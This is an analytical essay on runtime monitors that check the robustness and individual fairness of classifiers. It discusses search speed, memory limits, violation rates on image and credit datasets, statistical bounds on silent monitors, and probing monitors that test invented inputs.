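Gupta and colleagues timed the methods on image and fairness datasets. They used L∞ for the original images and the personal data, and L2 for the DINOv2 embeddings. Times are averages per decision, in milliseconds:

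| Data | Decisions | Numbers per input | Brute force | k-d tree | Another method | Memory for brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.71 | 6.09 | 1.87 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 2.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 3,072 | 5.47 | 32.04 | 9.73 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 150,500 | 260 | 7,730 | 620 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 64 GB |
| CIFAR-10, embeddings | 20,000 | 384 | 2.36 | 83.75 | 12.75 (sorting) | 0.4 GB |
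| CIFAR-100, embeddings | 20,000 | 384 | 4.53 | 59.26 | 37.80 (sorting) | 0.4 GB |
| ImageNet, embeddings | 10,000 | 384 | 32.78 | 200 | 60.25 (sorting) | 0.4 GB |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 (decision diagrams) | 0.2 GB |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 18 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.50 (decision diagrams) | 0.2 GB |
| Adult (incomes) | 48,800 | 15 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 5.38 (decision diagrams) | 0.25 GB |

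Brute force was fastest in all but two rows. On CIFAR-10, a k-d tree with 16 threads took half as long, and on the German data a k-d tree was faster by a hundredth of a millisecond. Gupta and colleagues attribute brute force's speed to the small number of decisions. An index takes time to build and rebuild, and with so few decisions it saves less time than that. Images also have many features, which leaves a k-d tree with little advantage even on a long history.

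The monitors ran on ordinary processors without graphics cards. An 8 GB laptop was enough for everything except the full ImageNet images, which needed a machine with 256 GB. Different experiments ran on different machines, so small differences between rows are not very informative. The different machines may explain why the ImageNet embeddings took longer than the CIFAR ones, although there were fewer of them and they had the same length.

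For personal data, this overhead is negligible, since a lender can easily spare a millisecond per application. Full-size images are harder to monitor. The 0.26-second average was measured as the memory grew from zero to 10,000 images. If search time is proportional to the number of stored images, the monitor would fall behind a camera that takes one picture per second after about 19,000 pictures, or a little over five hours. At 6.4 MB per image, 256 GB of memory would hold about 40,000 images. The image itself accounts for only 0.6 MB of that 6.4 MB, if each of its 150,500 numbers takes four bytes.

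Embeddings reduce the memory for 10,000 ImageNet pictures from 64 GB to less than 0.4 GB. But the operator then has to run the embedding model on every picture, and the monitor checks semantic robustness instead of robustness to small pixel changes.

### Ten million decisions

Gupta and colleagues tested the monitors on a long history of decisions using HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million entries. They gave each entry an invented output because they were measuring only speed. They ran the monitors with 12 and 24 features, and with ε set to 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05.

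The decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a large ε, when they were also faster than k-d trees that used the same L∞ distance. K-d trees did extremely well with L2. Brute force and sorting-based search performed reasonably well throughout. The amount of stored data helps explain the result for brute force. At the end of the HIGGS run with 24 features, it searches about 250 million stored numbers for each new decision, a sixth as many as at the end of the ImageNet run.

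Increasing ε made the cells larger, so there were fewer of them and the decision diagrams were smaller and faster. But the larger cells also contained more inputs that turned out to be too far away, and Clemont had to check these by brute force.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of features by picking random pixels from ImageNet pictures. The monitor started with 100,000 pictures in memory. Decision diagrams became the slowest method as the number of pixels grew, while k-d trees and sorting were about equally fast. In a separate test that began with an empty memory, splitting the pixels among processors made the searches much faster.

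No method was best in every case, so an operator has to choose one based on the number of features, the distance and the expected number of decisions. The choice affects only speed and memory, because all of these searches are exact and find the same witnesses.

### Approximate search

A monitor can also save time by accepting some errors. The best-known approximate method, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts points into buckets using random functions chosen so that nearby points share a bucket more often than distant ones. The search then checks only the stored points in the new point's bucket. Since neighbours can land in different buckets by chance, the method keeps several tables, each with its own random functions.

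Suppose a random function gives two neighbours the same value with probability 0.9 and two distant points the same value with probability 0.5. If a table puts two points in the same bucket only when they match on all ten of its functions, these probabilities fall to about 35% and 0.1%. With ten such tables, the search misses a given neighbour with probability (1 − 0.9¹⁰)¹⁰, about 1.4%, but examines only about 1% of the distant points.

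Gupta and colleagues note that approximate search can cause both false alarms and missed violations. False alarms are easy to avoid if the monitor still has the original inputs, because it can compute the exact distance to each point the search returns. Missed violations are harder to avoid because the monitor can't check past decisions that the search doesn't return.

The guarantees of these methods are also weaker than a monitor needs. *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (Danait, Das and Bhore, 2025) gives the usual guarantee that if some stored point is within r of the new one, the search will probably return a point within c·r, where c is greater than 1. With r = 0.05 and c = 2, the search may return an applicant who is 0.08 away and miss one who is 0.02 away. The monitor would then discard the first applicant as too distant and never check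 the second.

The guarantee also covers only one returned point, but a witness set should contain every conflicting decision. If a single memory stores decisions with different outputs, the returned point may have the same output as the new decision. Keeping a separate memory for each label would prevent that, but the witness set could still be incomplete.

### Attackers who learn from the monitor's answers

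The usual guarantees assume that queries don't depend on earlier answers. An attacker who can see a monitor's alarms could violate this assumption by learning which neighbours the search overlooks and then submitting such a pair. Kapralov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the number of queries needed for this kind of attack on standard hashing grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored points.

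*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) proposes several defences. One returns a valid neighbour chosen uniformly at random, so the answers reveal very little about the hash functions. It needs hardly more memory than ordinary hashing, but it becomes slow when many more points are within c·r of the query than within r, and an attacker can arrange the data that way.

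Other defences in the paper avoid this weakness by keeping many independent copies of the hash tables and combining their answers with random noise. The number of copies grows with the square root of the number of queries. A monitor makes one query per decision, so a million decisions would require on the order of 1,000 copies.

For inputs with few features, Andoni and colleagues also give a method that, with high probability, answers every possible query correctly. When it does, an attacker can't find a neighbour that the search misses. The method needs more memory, and for strings of bits, the case they work out, the increase is by a factor equal to the number of features. This might suit a lender that uses 15 features, but not a camera, whose images have far more.

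These results do not fully cover monitoring. They hold even if the attacker chooses the original data and picks each query after seeing earlier answers, but only if any later additions to the data are fixed in advance. A monitor stores every query as a decision, so an attacker who adapts the queries also adapts the additions. Exact search avoids this problem because it never misses a neighbour, which is a good reason to use it as long as it is fast enough when decisions might come from an attacker.

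### Why the monitor keeps every decision

If the lender's monitor had deleted A's record to save space, it would have missed the violation with B. Keeping a more compact summary of the past does not work in general either. Suppose the lender approves or refuses each of 1,000 applicants, no two of them similar. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, and any two differ in the decision for at least one applicant. If the lender later approves an identical applicant, an exact monitor must raise an alarm after one history but not the other. It therefore needs a different memory state for every history, which takes at least 1,000 bits.

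Danait and colleagues prove a similar limit for approximate search. Suppose every non-empty neighbourhood contains about m points. A method that sees each of n points once and answers each query correctly with probability at least 2/3 needs a number of bits proportional to n/m. If neighbourhoods contain only a few points, as with separate photographs, the memory must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. However, the limit is in bits, and a full record takes far more than one bit, so there may be room for compression.

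Danait and colleagues show that a random sample of past inputs can be enough to find a neighbour where inputs are close together. Suppose a lender has a million past applicants, each new applicant resembles about 3,000 of them, and the monitor keeps one record in a thousand. Under their assumptions, the chance that the sample includes none of the 3,000 is e⁻³, or about 5%.

But a monitor that searches only a sample of past decisions detects some conflicts more reliably than others. If the lender approved all 3,000 and now refuses someone similar, the monitor will probably detect the conflict. If the lender wrongly refused one of the 3,000 and now approves someone similar, only the refused applicant's record reveals the conflict, and the chance that the sample includes that record is one in a thousand.

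The monitor's memory stops growing if the number of possible inputs is finite, because the monitor can merge identical decisions and count them. If the lender rounded income and debt to two decimal places, there would be 10,201 possible applicants, and the monitor would store at most 20,402 distinct decisions, however many people applied. With 15 features of 20 values each, there would be more than 10¹⁹ possible applicants, so merging would rarely help.

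A group-fairness monitor, by contrast, can compare approval rates between two groups using four numbers, the counts of applicants and approvals in each group. *FairMon*, a tool by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, computes such rates from running sums and counts. One of its data sources is a European Union database of content moderation decisions, to which Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day. At that rate, a monitor that compares pairs of decisions would hold as many decisions in memory after two days as at the end of the HIGGS test.

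The monitor still needs the stored decisions. The four counts would be the same if B had received the loan and someone else in B's group had been refused, so they do not show whether similar people got the same answer.

An operator can limit the memory by checking only recent decisions. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of checking whether two people from different groups with the same credit score got different answers in the last ten rounds. A lender could keep only its latest 10,000 decisions, which would also reduce the personal data it holds. Each search would then take about the same time however long the monitor had been running. But the monitor would miss the violation if 10,000 other people applied between A and B.

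## What monitors have flagged in tests, and what silence tells

Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont on streams of images and of personal records and reported each classifier's violation rate, which they define as the average number of inputs for which the monitor detected a violation. Clemont's searches are exact, so every alarm in these tests is a real violation of the condition the monitor checked. But a monitor can flag a pair of similar inputs only if both arrive, so the rate depends on the stream as well as the classifier.

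### Images altered on purpose

Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst performing models from RobustBench for each of three image datasets. They gave each model a stream of images, some with adversarial changes. They set ε to the usual limits, 8/255 for the CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet, so the monitor's measure of similarity matched the changes these models are meant to withstand.

| Images | Decisions | Violations, base model | Violations, robust model |
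|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.948 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 0.344 | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.767 | 0.186 |

The paper labels these columns as percentages, but the numbers look like fractions, so 0.948 would mean 94.8%. If it meant 0.948%, the monitor would have flagged only about 190 of 20,000 decisions by a CIFAR-10 model with no defence against attacks. RobustBench lists its undefended CIFAR-10 model as 94.8% accurate on ordinary images and 0% accurate under attack, so an attack changes the label of every image the model would otherwise get right. The robust model's figure of 0.196 also fits, because RobustBench lists that model as about 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and 73.7% accurate under attack, a loss of 20 percentage points.

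The fractions also seem to be shares of the altered images rather than of all decisions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a stream of 20,000 probably contained each image and one altered copy. The first of each pair to arrive has no counterpart to conflict with yet, so only about half of the decisions could have caused an alarm.

On this reading, the robust models did much better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but hardly any better on CIFAR-100. One reason is that the CIFAR-100 base model was also trained against attacks. Another is that a monitor counts changes of label, not mistakes. According to RobustBench, attacks reduce the base model's accuracy from about 54% to 19%, and the robust model's from about 75% to 43%. Each model goes from right to wrong on about a third of the images, so their violation rates are almost equal, although the robust model is right more than twice as often under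 attack.

Gupta and colleagues argue that monitoring is needed because nearly all the rates are above zero. The image results support this less than they seem to, because the close pairs came from the altered copies. Whoever made the copies could have obtained much the same numbers by comparing each copy's label with its original's. The test does show that a monitor can find violations in a large network without being told which images belong together, but not how often violations occur when nobody is attacking.

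### Frost, fog and the embedding distance

For semantic robustness, Gupta and colleagues corrupted images with effects such as frost and fog, at several levels of severity. They counted two images as similar if the L2 distance between their DINOv2 embeddings was at most 7.5, or 12.5 for ImageNet.

In most cases, the violation rate fell as the corruption became more severe, though changes in contrast did not follow this pattern. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavy corruption moves an image's embedding so far from the original's that the monitor no longer counts the two as similar and so ignores any difference in their labels.

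If they are right, a monitor can raise fewer alarms when the classifier performs worse. Suppose light fog leaves 80% of photographs within ε of their clear originals and changes the label of a tenth of those. The monitor then flags 8% of all the photographs. If heavy fog leaves only 10% within ε and changes the label of half of those, the monitor flags 5%. An operator who watched only the alarm rate would conclude that the classifier performs better in heavy fog.

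### Personal records

The fairness tests used standard datasets about people, and the models received the records as a sequence of individuals. Any close pairs came from people who really were alike in the data. Gupta and colleagues monitored networks from two sources, CertiFair and LCIFR, and compared a base network with one trained for fairness. The unit here really is per cent:

| Data | People | CertiFair, base | CertiFair, fair | LCIFR, base | LCIFR, fair |
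|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 23.2% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 55.4% | 40.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In each pair of columns, training for fairness lowered the rate or left it at zero. The most surprising result is on COMPAS, where the monitor flagged about 2,500 of 6,200 decisions by a network trained to be fair. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) had certified its fair COMPAS network as 100% globally fair. Its fair German network reached only 93 to 95%, yet the monitor flagged none of that network's decisions.

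A 100% certificate would have ruled out every alarm if the verifier and the monitor had examined the same network with the same similarity rule, but their rules were different. Khedr and Shoukry verified the strict comparison, in which only the protected attribute differs, and a version that also allows small differences in numerical attributes, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The margin for those differences was probably 0.05, because their certified figure for the base network on Adult matches the one from a separate experiment that used 0.05. The monitor used an L∞ limit of 0.16. If ages run from 17 to 90, 0.05 is less than 4 years and 0.16 is almost 12.

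The networks may also have differed, and a copy retrained with the same method would need its own certificate. Either way, the 40.6% doesn't refute the published certificate. It means that many people within 0.16 of each other got opposite predictions, which is unsurprising for any classifier with a class boundary in a crowded region.

The low rates for LCIFR are just as hard to interpret. The similarity rule of Ruoss and colleagues ignores race. If race has its own 0-or-1 columns and the monitor includes them in the L∞ distance, two people of different races are at distance 1, so the monitor would never compare them and would miss the pairs the rule is meant to protect. Gupta and colleagues say they use Biswas and Rajan's definition, which concerns pairs that differ in a protected attribute, but their results table lists only an ordinary L∞ limit.

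Differences in data scaling may explain why the two base networks for Adult have such different rates, 23.2% and 0.1%. If one dataset maps ages 17–90 to the range 0–1 and another expresses them in standard deviations of 14 years, then 0.16 corresponds to almost 12 years in the first and about 2 in the second. The table is much better for comparing a base network with its fair counterpart than for comparing CertiFair with LCIFR.

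### The same classifier can produce different rates

A violation rate of 40.6% does not mean that 40.6% of similar pairs got different labels. A decision counts as soon as it conflicts with one earlier decision. If a new person has k similar predecessors, and each got a different label with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 1%, this is 39% for 50 similar predecessors and 87% for 200. The rate therefore tends to rise as a stream gets longer, even if the classifier and the population stay the same.

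The number of alarms also depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose a lender approves ten near-identical applicants and refuses an eleventh who resembles them all. The monitor raises one alarm with ten witnesses if the refusal comes last, but ten alarms with one witness each if it comes first. Both orders produce the same ten violating pairs, so anyone comparing two classifiers should either run them on the same inputs in the same order or count violating pairs instead of alarms.

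### How close unaltered photographs come

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212, about seven times the monitor's limit of 8/255. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. The training set has 50,000 ordinary images in ten equal classes, which gives about 1.1 billion pairs from different classes. None of these pairs is close enough for a monitor to compare.

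For a subset of ImageNet classes, the smallest distances were 0.180 and 0.224, at least eleven times the limit of 4/255. Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of exceptions from their figures, including three pairs of duplicate images and two very noisy ones. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they found one image that appears twice with different ground-truth labels. A monitor would not flag even that pair, because a fixed classifier gives both copies the same label, although that label counts as wrong for at least one of them.

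These distances are between images with different true labels, whereas a monitor compares the labels a classifier gives. But the distances still limit what could cause an alarm. If two unaltered CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 of each other caused one, they would have the same true label, and the classifier would be wrong about at least one of them. Such near-copies might come from a camera pointed at a still scene or from users who upload the same picture twice, but collections of separate photographs contain few of them.

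Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. It then labels every image correctly and gives the same label to everything less than r away. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. The classifier still has a class boundary, but no image in the collection lies on it.

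Yang and colleagues measured only particular image collections, which don't cover every image a camera might capture. They did not measure CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet, where the gaps between classes may be smaller because many classes look alike, such as ImageNet's dog breeds. An attacker can also deliberately place an image in one of these gaps.

### What to expect from a silent monitor

Khedr and Shoukry's experiments show how a monitor could stay silent even when a classifier is unfair. With a margin of 0.03 on the Adult data, their verifier found no unfair pair around any person in the training data. But when it searched all possible people, it found unfair pairs in 34% of the parts into which they had divided the input space. A monitor with the same margin would raise no alarm if the applicants were exactly the people in the training data.

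A simple calculation shows how long a monitor may have to wait. Suppose two inputs drawn at random are within ε of each other with probability p, and the classifier gives a close pair different outputs with probability q. Since n decisions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of violations is

n(n − 1)pq/2.

The pairs overlap, but expected values add up whether or not the pairs are independent. With p = 10⁻⁸ and q = 0.01, the formula gives:

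| Decisions | Expected close pairs | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

After 10,000 decisions, the monitor has probably not compared the outputs of a single close pair. Even a terrible classifier that gave different outputs to every close pair would cause only half a violation on average. If close pairs turn up roughly independently, the monitor would stay silent about 61% of the time, so silence at that stage hardly distinguishes a good classifier from a terrible one. Silence becomes informative after a million decisions, because by then the first classifier should have caused about 50 violations and the terrible one about 5,000.

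An operator can learn more from a monitor's silence by also counting the close pairs that received matching outputs. If 300 independent close pairs all match, q is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher q would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. With p = 10⁻⁸, collecting 300 close pairs takes about 245,000 decisions. In practice, many pairs may share one common input, in which case they are not independent and 300 of them provide less evidence.

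### A bound on the first alarm

A different calculation needs no values for p and q. Suppose the classifier stays fixed and the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that the same inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from an unchanging population are exchangeable. The probability that the first alarm comes exactly at decision n + 1 is then at most

2/(n + 1).

This bound is not in Gupta and colleagues' paper, but it follows from a counting argument:

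1. If the first alarm comes at decision n + 1, the first n decisions contain no violation, but the first n + 1 do. The last decision must therefore belong to every violation among them.
2. Pick any one of these violations. It consists of two decisions, and a decision that belongs to every violation must be one of the two. So at most two of the n + 1 decisions can belong to every violation.
3. Since all orders are equally likely, each decision has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of coming last. The chance that one of these two comes last is at most 2/(n + 1).

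For n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02%. It holds for every fixed classifier, every population and every choice of ε and δ.

The argument extends to longer periods. If the monitor is silent for n decisions and raises its first alarm by decision m, then at least one decision in the chosen violation came after the first n. The probability of this is at most

1 − n(n − 1)/(m(m − 1)).

With n = 10,000, the bound is about 2% for a first alarm within the next 100 decisions, but 75% for one within the next 10,000. A long silence followed at once by an alarm is therefore unlikely, but one followed by an alarm before the stream has doubled in length may not be.

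Both bounds apply to the joint probability of a silent start and a later alarm. Once the silence has occurred, the probability of an alarm can be much higher. Suppose every applicant is an exact copy of either A or B, with equal probability. Ten decisions cause no alarm only if all ten applicants are copies of the same person, which has probability 1/512. The next applicant then causes an alarm with probability 1/2. The joint probability is 1/1,024, well within the bound of 2/11, but an operator who read 2/11 as the risk after ten silent decisions would badly underestimate it.

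The bounds also fail when the order of the inputs matters. A lender might see 10,000 applicants who are far from the approval threshold, then many who are near it once a recession begins. An attacker can trigger the alarm after any length of silence by submitting a slightly altered copy of an earlier image. Video from a moving camera is not exchangeable either, since neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do.

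### Crowded boundaries

Unlike the classes in CIFAR-10, loan applicants usually have no gap between them. Their incomes and debts vary almost continuously, so some people will be just above any threshold and others just below it.

Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly over all incomes and debts from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, two random applicants have about a 0.95% chance of being similar, and the 0.20 rule gives opposite answers to about 2.7% of similar pairs. The expected number of violations rises about a hundredfold, from 1.3 after 100 applicants to about 130 after 1,000.

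A monitor is bound to raise an alarm eventually if applicants arrive independently from a fixed population and a random pair has a positive probability pq of being a violation. We can split the first n applicants into n/2 separate pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Each pair is independently a violation with probability pq, so the probability that none of them is a violation is (1 − pq)^(n/2), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability pq is positive whenever people apply on both sides of some stretch of the class boundary, even if few do.

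In the even population, the violation rate, which is the share of decisions that cause alarms, approaches about 16% as the monitor stores more decisions. An applicant can conflict with someone only if possible applicants within ε get the opposite answer. This is true of about 16% of applicants, those at whom the classifier is not locally robust. Once the monitor has stored enough decisions, almost all new applicants in this group conflict with an earlier one. For a lender with many applicants, the violation rate therefore measures the share who apply near the threshold. A short stream gives a lower rate because many of those people apply before anyone they conflict with.

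An operator can calculate this long-run rate in advance for a rule as simple as the lender's. If the real rate settles near it, the operator learns little from the alarms. It would be more surprising if the monitor raised no alarms in such a busy stream, which might mean that people near the threshold have stopped applying or that the monitor isn't working.

### Group-fairness monitors estimate a rate

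Monitors for group fairness estimate a number, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates, and many also report how far off the estimate may be. If such a monitor outputs an interval from −2 to +3 percentage points, a difference of 10 points is unlikely. An empty witness set provides no comparable limit on how often the classifier treats similar people differently.

In their 2025 paper, Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for these intervals. A monitor is pointwise sound if, at each time t, its interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error. It is uniformly sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its intervals contain the true value, from the first observation onwards. In symbols, where Iₜ is the interval at time t:

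- **Pointwise:** for every t, P(true value is in Iₜ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- **Uniform:** P(for every t, true value is in Iₜ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Cano and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so the true average is 0. After t tosses, the monitor outputs the average so far, plus or minus √((2/t)·ln(2/δ)). With δ = 5%, this margin is 0.086 after 1,000 tosses. At any one time, the interval contains 0 with probability at least 95%. But the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and the average occasionally strays further from 0 than any fixed multiple of 1/√t, so if the monitor runs forever, its interval misses 0 at some time with probability 1. They note that every monitor with a fixed chance of error at each step has this weakness.

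Pointwise soundness is enough if an auditor checks a lender once, at a time fixed in advance. But if the monitor flags the lender as soon as its interval excludes equal treatment, a pointwise sound monitor can eventually flag a perfectly fair lender. Uniform soundness limits the probability of this to δ.

A uniform guarantee requires a wider interval. Henzinger and colleagues obtain one kind of uniform guarantee by allowing an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at time t, which adds up to δ over all times. With δ = 5%, compared with an interval that is valid only at a single time, theirs is about 2.2 times as wide after 1,000 observations and nearly 3 times as wide after a million.

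### The assumptions behind the intervals

Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the process that generates the data. One model in the 2025 paper lets each event depend on a hidden state, which changes at random according to fixed probabilities. The monitor assumes that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern, and needs an upper limit on the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps the process takes to forget where it started. For the long-run frequency of a single yes-or-no event, the pointwise margin is

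√(9τ·ln(2/δ)/(2t)).

With τ = 10 and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4 percentage points after 100,000 observations, compared with the usual margin of about 0.4 points for independent observations. If the operator assumes too short a mixing time, the interval will be too narrow and the guarantee will no longer hold. Henzinger and colleagues give tighter intervals that require fewer assumptions for monitors that can observe the states directly.

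Decisions can also change the population they are made about. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose loans affect people's credit scores. If someone in a group of N people repays a loan, their score rises by one point and the group's average by 1/N. If they default, both fall by the same amounts. After each event, the monitor gives an interval estimate of the current gap between two groups' average scores. It requires information about how each event changes the average, but not about how the bank decides or how likely people are to repay. The researchers tested it on simulated lending and on a simulated agency that divides its attention between places where incidents occur.

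Some questions can't be answered without such assumptions. Cano and colleagues consider a coin that lands tails for k tosses and heads from then on, where k may be any number or infinite. After a million tails, no monitor can tell whether the long-run share of heads will be 0 or 100%. Similarly, when a monitor that compares pairs of decisions has flagged nothing so far, we can't tell whether it will flag something later unless we know something about future inputs.

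Baumeister and colleagues take a simpler approach in FairMon. It computes group rates from the record so far, or from a recent period, and warns when the difference passes a threshold. Their paper describes no confidence intervals. The rates are exact for the observed record, so they need none there, but early warnings can mislead about the underlying classifier. If every applicant in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of approval, the groups' approval rates differ by more than 10 percentage points about 43% of the time. FairMon can reduce this problem by pulling a rate towards a value chosen in advance until enough data has arrived.

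In one test, FairMon tracked the Google Play Store's moderation decisions during December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that a shortage of fluent human moderators may explain some of the differences between languages. A monitor that looked for pairs of similar posts with different outcomes could have missed this pattern, since a person on Friday and a machine on Saturday might make the same decision about the same post.

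## Comparing live inputs with hypothetical ones

A passive monitor compares only decisions the classifier has already made, so after the lender approves A, it has to wait until someone like B applies. A probing monitor also runs the classifier on invented inputs close to the live one. After A's approval, it could try an applicant with income 0.60 and debt 0.42, who is 0.02 away from A and has a score of 0.18. The classifier refuses this applicant, so the monitor raises an alarm immediately, even if B never applies.

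Baum and colleagues proposed a probing monitor to help people who oversee automated decisions, and Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe it in more detail.

### Every live input against every possible input

Let I be the set of inputs that people have actually submitted. Under Baum and colleagues' definition, a classifier D treats the people in I fairly if

for every x in I and every x′ in X, d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ f(d_X(x, x′)).

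The function f takes the distance between two inputs and gives the largest permitted distance between their outputs. If f equals δ up to distance ε and is infinite beyond it, the definition requires local robustness at every live input, which is stricter than runtime robustness.

Baum and colleagues offer this definition as an improvement on the Lipschitz condition, to which they have three objections.

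The first problem with the Lipschitz condition is that its limit, L times the distance between two people, is too rigid. In an invented example from Biewer and colleagues, a hiring program combines five marks into an overall score. John has a skill mark of 0.20 and scores 0.53 overall. Synthia has a skill mark of 0.19 and the same other marks, but scores 0.50 because the program rewards a minimum level of skill. The two are 0.0045 apart under the distance they use, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow the difference in their scores. A modified program gives John 0.67 and someone with a skill mark of 0.13 only 0.49. Biewer and colleagues consider this gap unfair, but the Lipschitz condition accepts it, because these two are 0.031 apart and L = 6.7 allows a difference of 0.21. Their example of f multiplies the distance by 8 up to 0.01, by 4 up to 0.1 and by 2 beyond that, then adds 0.001. It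 accepts the difference between John and Synthia but rejects the larger gap, because it allows a difference of only 0.126 at that distance.

That f allows a difference of 0.081 at distance 0.01 but only about 0.041 just beyond it, so people who are slightly less similar have to receive more similar scores. Biewer and colleagues chose this f only as an illustration, and a function that rises steeply and then levels off would avoid the problem.

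Their second objection is that the Lipschitz condition also covers people who will never apply and combinations of features that describe nobody. Unfairness harms real applicants but is at most a threat when the applicant is hypothetical.

The third objection is that a monitor cannot compare each live input with every possible input. Baum and colleagues' definition also requires this comparison, so their monitor searches for a violation instead of checking every possible input.

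### How the search works

The search uses a fairness score, which is the permitted difference minus the actual one:

F(x, x′) = f(d_X(x, x′)) − d_Z(D(x), D(x′)).

A negative score means that x and x′ form a violation. For a live input x, the monitor looks for the lowest score as follows:

1. It starts with x itself as the current invented input.
2. It changes the current invented input slightly and runs the classifier on the result.
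3. It computes the new input's fairness score against x and keeps the pair if the score is the lowest so far.
4. If the new score is lower than the current one, it moves to the new input. If the new score is higher by Δ, it still moves with probability e^(−βΔ), where the operator chooses β.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then returns the pair with the lowest score.

This method is a form of simulated annealing. Occasionally accepting a higher score helps the search leave points where every small change makes the score worse. With β = 20, for example, it accepts an increase of 0.05 about 37% of the time.

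The monitor then divides the lowest score by the permitted difference for that pair. A result of −1 means the outputs differ by twice this limit. For John and the candidate with a skill mark of 0.13, the result is −0.43 because their outputs differ by 1.43 times the limit.

Biewer and colleagues interpret positive results on a scale from 0 (almost unfair) to 1 (as fair as possible), but this can be misleading. The search starts by comparing John with himself, which gives a fairness score of f(0) = 0.001 and a final result of 1. In the original hiring program, the difference between John and Synthia uses up 82% of the limit, but their fairness score is 0.007, so the search keeps the lower score of 0.001. Searching for the lowest score after dividing by the limit would fix this.

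The search also works less well when a classifier returns only labels. With δ = 0.5, every neighbour with the same label has a fairness score of 0.5 and every other neighbour has −0.5, so the search has no gradient to follow and moves at random. This hardly matters for A, because the lender would refuse about 32% of possible applicants within 0.05 of A, and ten random guesses would find one of them 98% of the time. For an applicant with income 0.69 and debt 0.40, only 0.5% of the neighbours would get the opposite decision, and a 98% chance of finding one would take about 780 guesses.

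### Examples of what it can find

Baum and colleagues' main example is an invented university that scores applicants to a PhD programme by their previous university's rank, their grades and a test result. An employee rejects low scorers unless something seems wrong with the score. Of 4,096 applicants, the monitor flags three:

- **Alexa** has a low score and would be rejected. Her invented counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers, yet scores high enough to stay in. The employee finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other one.
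- **John** has an average score, but his counterpart scores much lower. The employee looks at his grades and his test result of 13% and rejects him.
- **Eugene** has a top score and his counterpart an average one. Either score would keep him in, so nothing changes.

The story shows what an overseer could learn from a counterpart, but its numbers are made up and can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail. The lender's monitor would flag far more people. If 4,096 applicants were spread evenly over all incomes and debts, about 650 would have a neighbour with the opposite answer. The lender's program returns labels, which can't change gradually as the university's scores can.

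Biewer and colleagues used the same kind of search in research on software with hidden functions, such as the programs that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. They recorded drives in two Audi A6 cars and built a simple model that predicts nitrogen oxide emissions from speed and acceleration. They then searched for drives that stayed within 15 km/h of the official test's speed at every moment but had very different predicted emissions. For the 2020 car, the model predicted 86 mg/km in the official test and 182 mg/km in a drive that the search found. For the 2021 car, it predicted 9 mg/km in the test, and 100 searches found nothing above 11 mg/km. These are predictions, and the researchers left driving the new speed profiles to later work.

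Biewer and colleagues had only toy examples of decisions about people. They planned to build the monitor into a real system and try it with people who make hiring decisions. Three years later, Baumeister and colleagues wrote that the available monitoring tools still had "several critical shortcomings" for overseeing decisions about people. Their tool, FairMon, measures differences between groups.

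### Whether the other applicant has to exist

Baum and colleagues considered comparing real applicants only with each other but rejected the idea. The overseer would then discover that the system had wronged Alexa only if someone with her grades and test result happened to apply from the next university in the ranking, though her rejection would be equally unfair either way.

Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, see it as an advantage that runtime robustness considers "only those inputs that matter". They mention just one earlier work on monitoring individual fairness, which also compares stored decisions, so they don't answer Baum and colleagues' argument directly.

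Baum and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, object to global requirements because most possible inputs never occur. Both groups therefore require the person who might be wronged to be real, but only Gupta and colleagues also require this of the person used for comparison.

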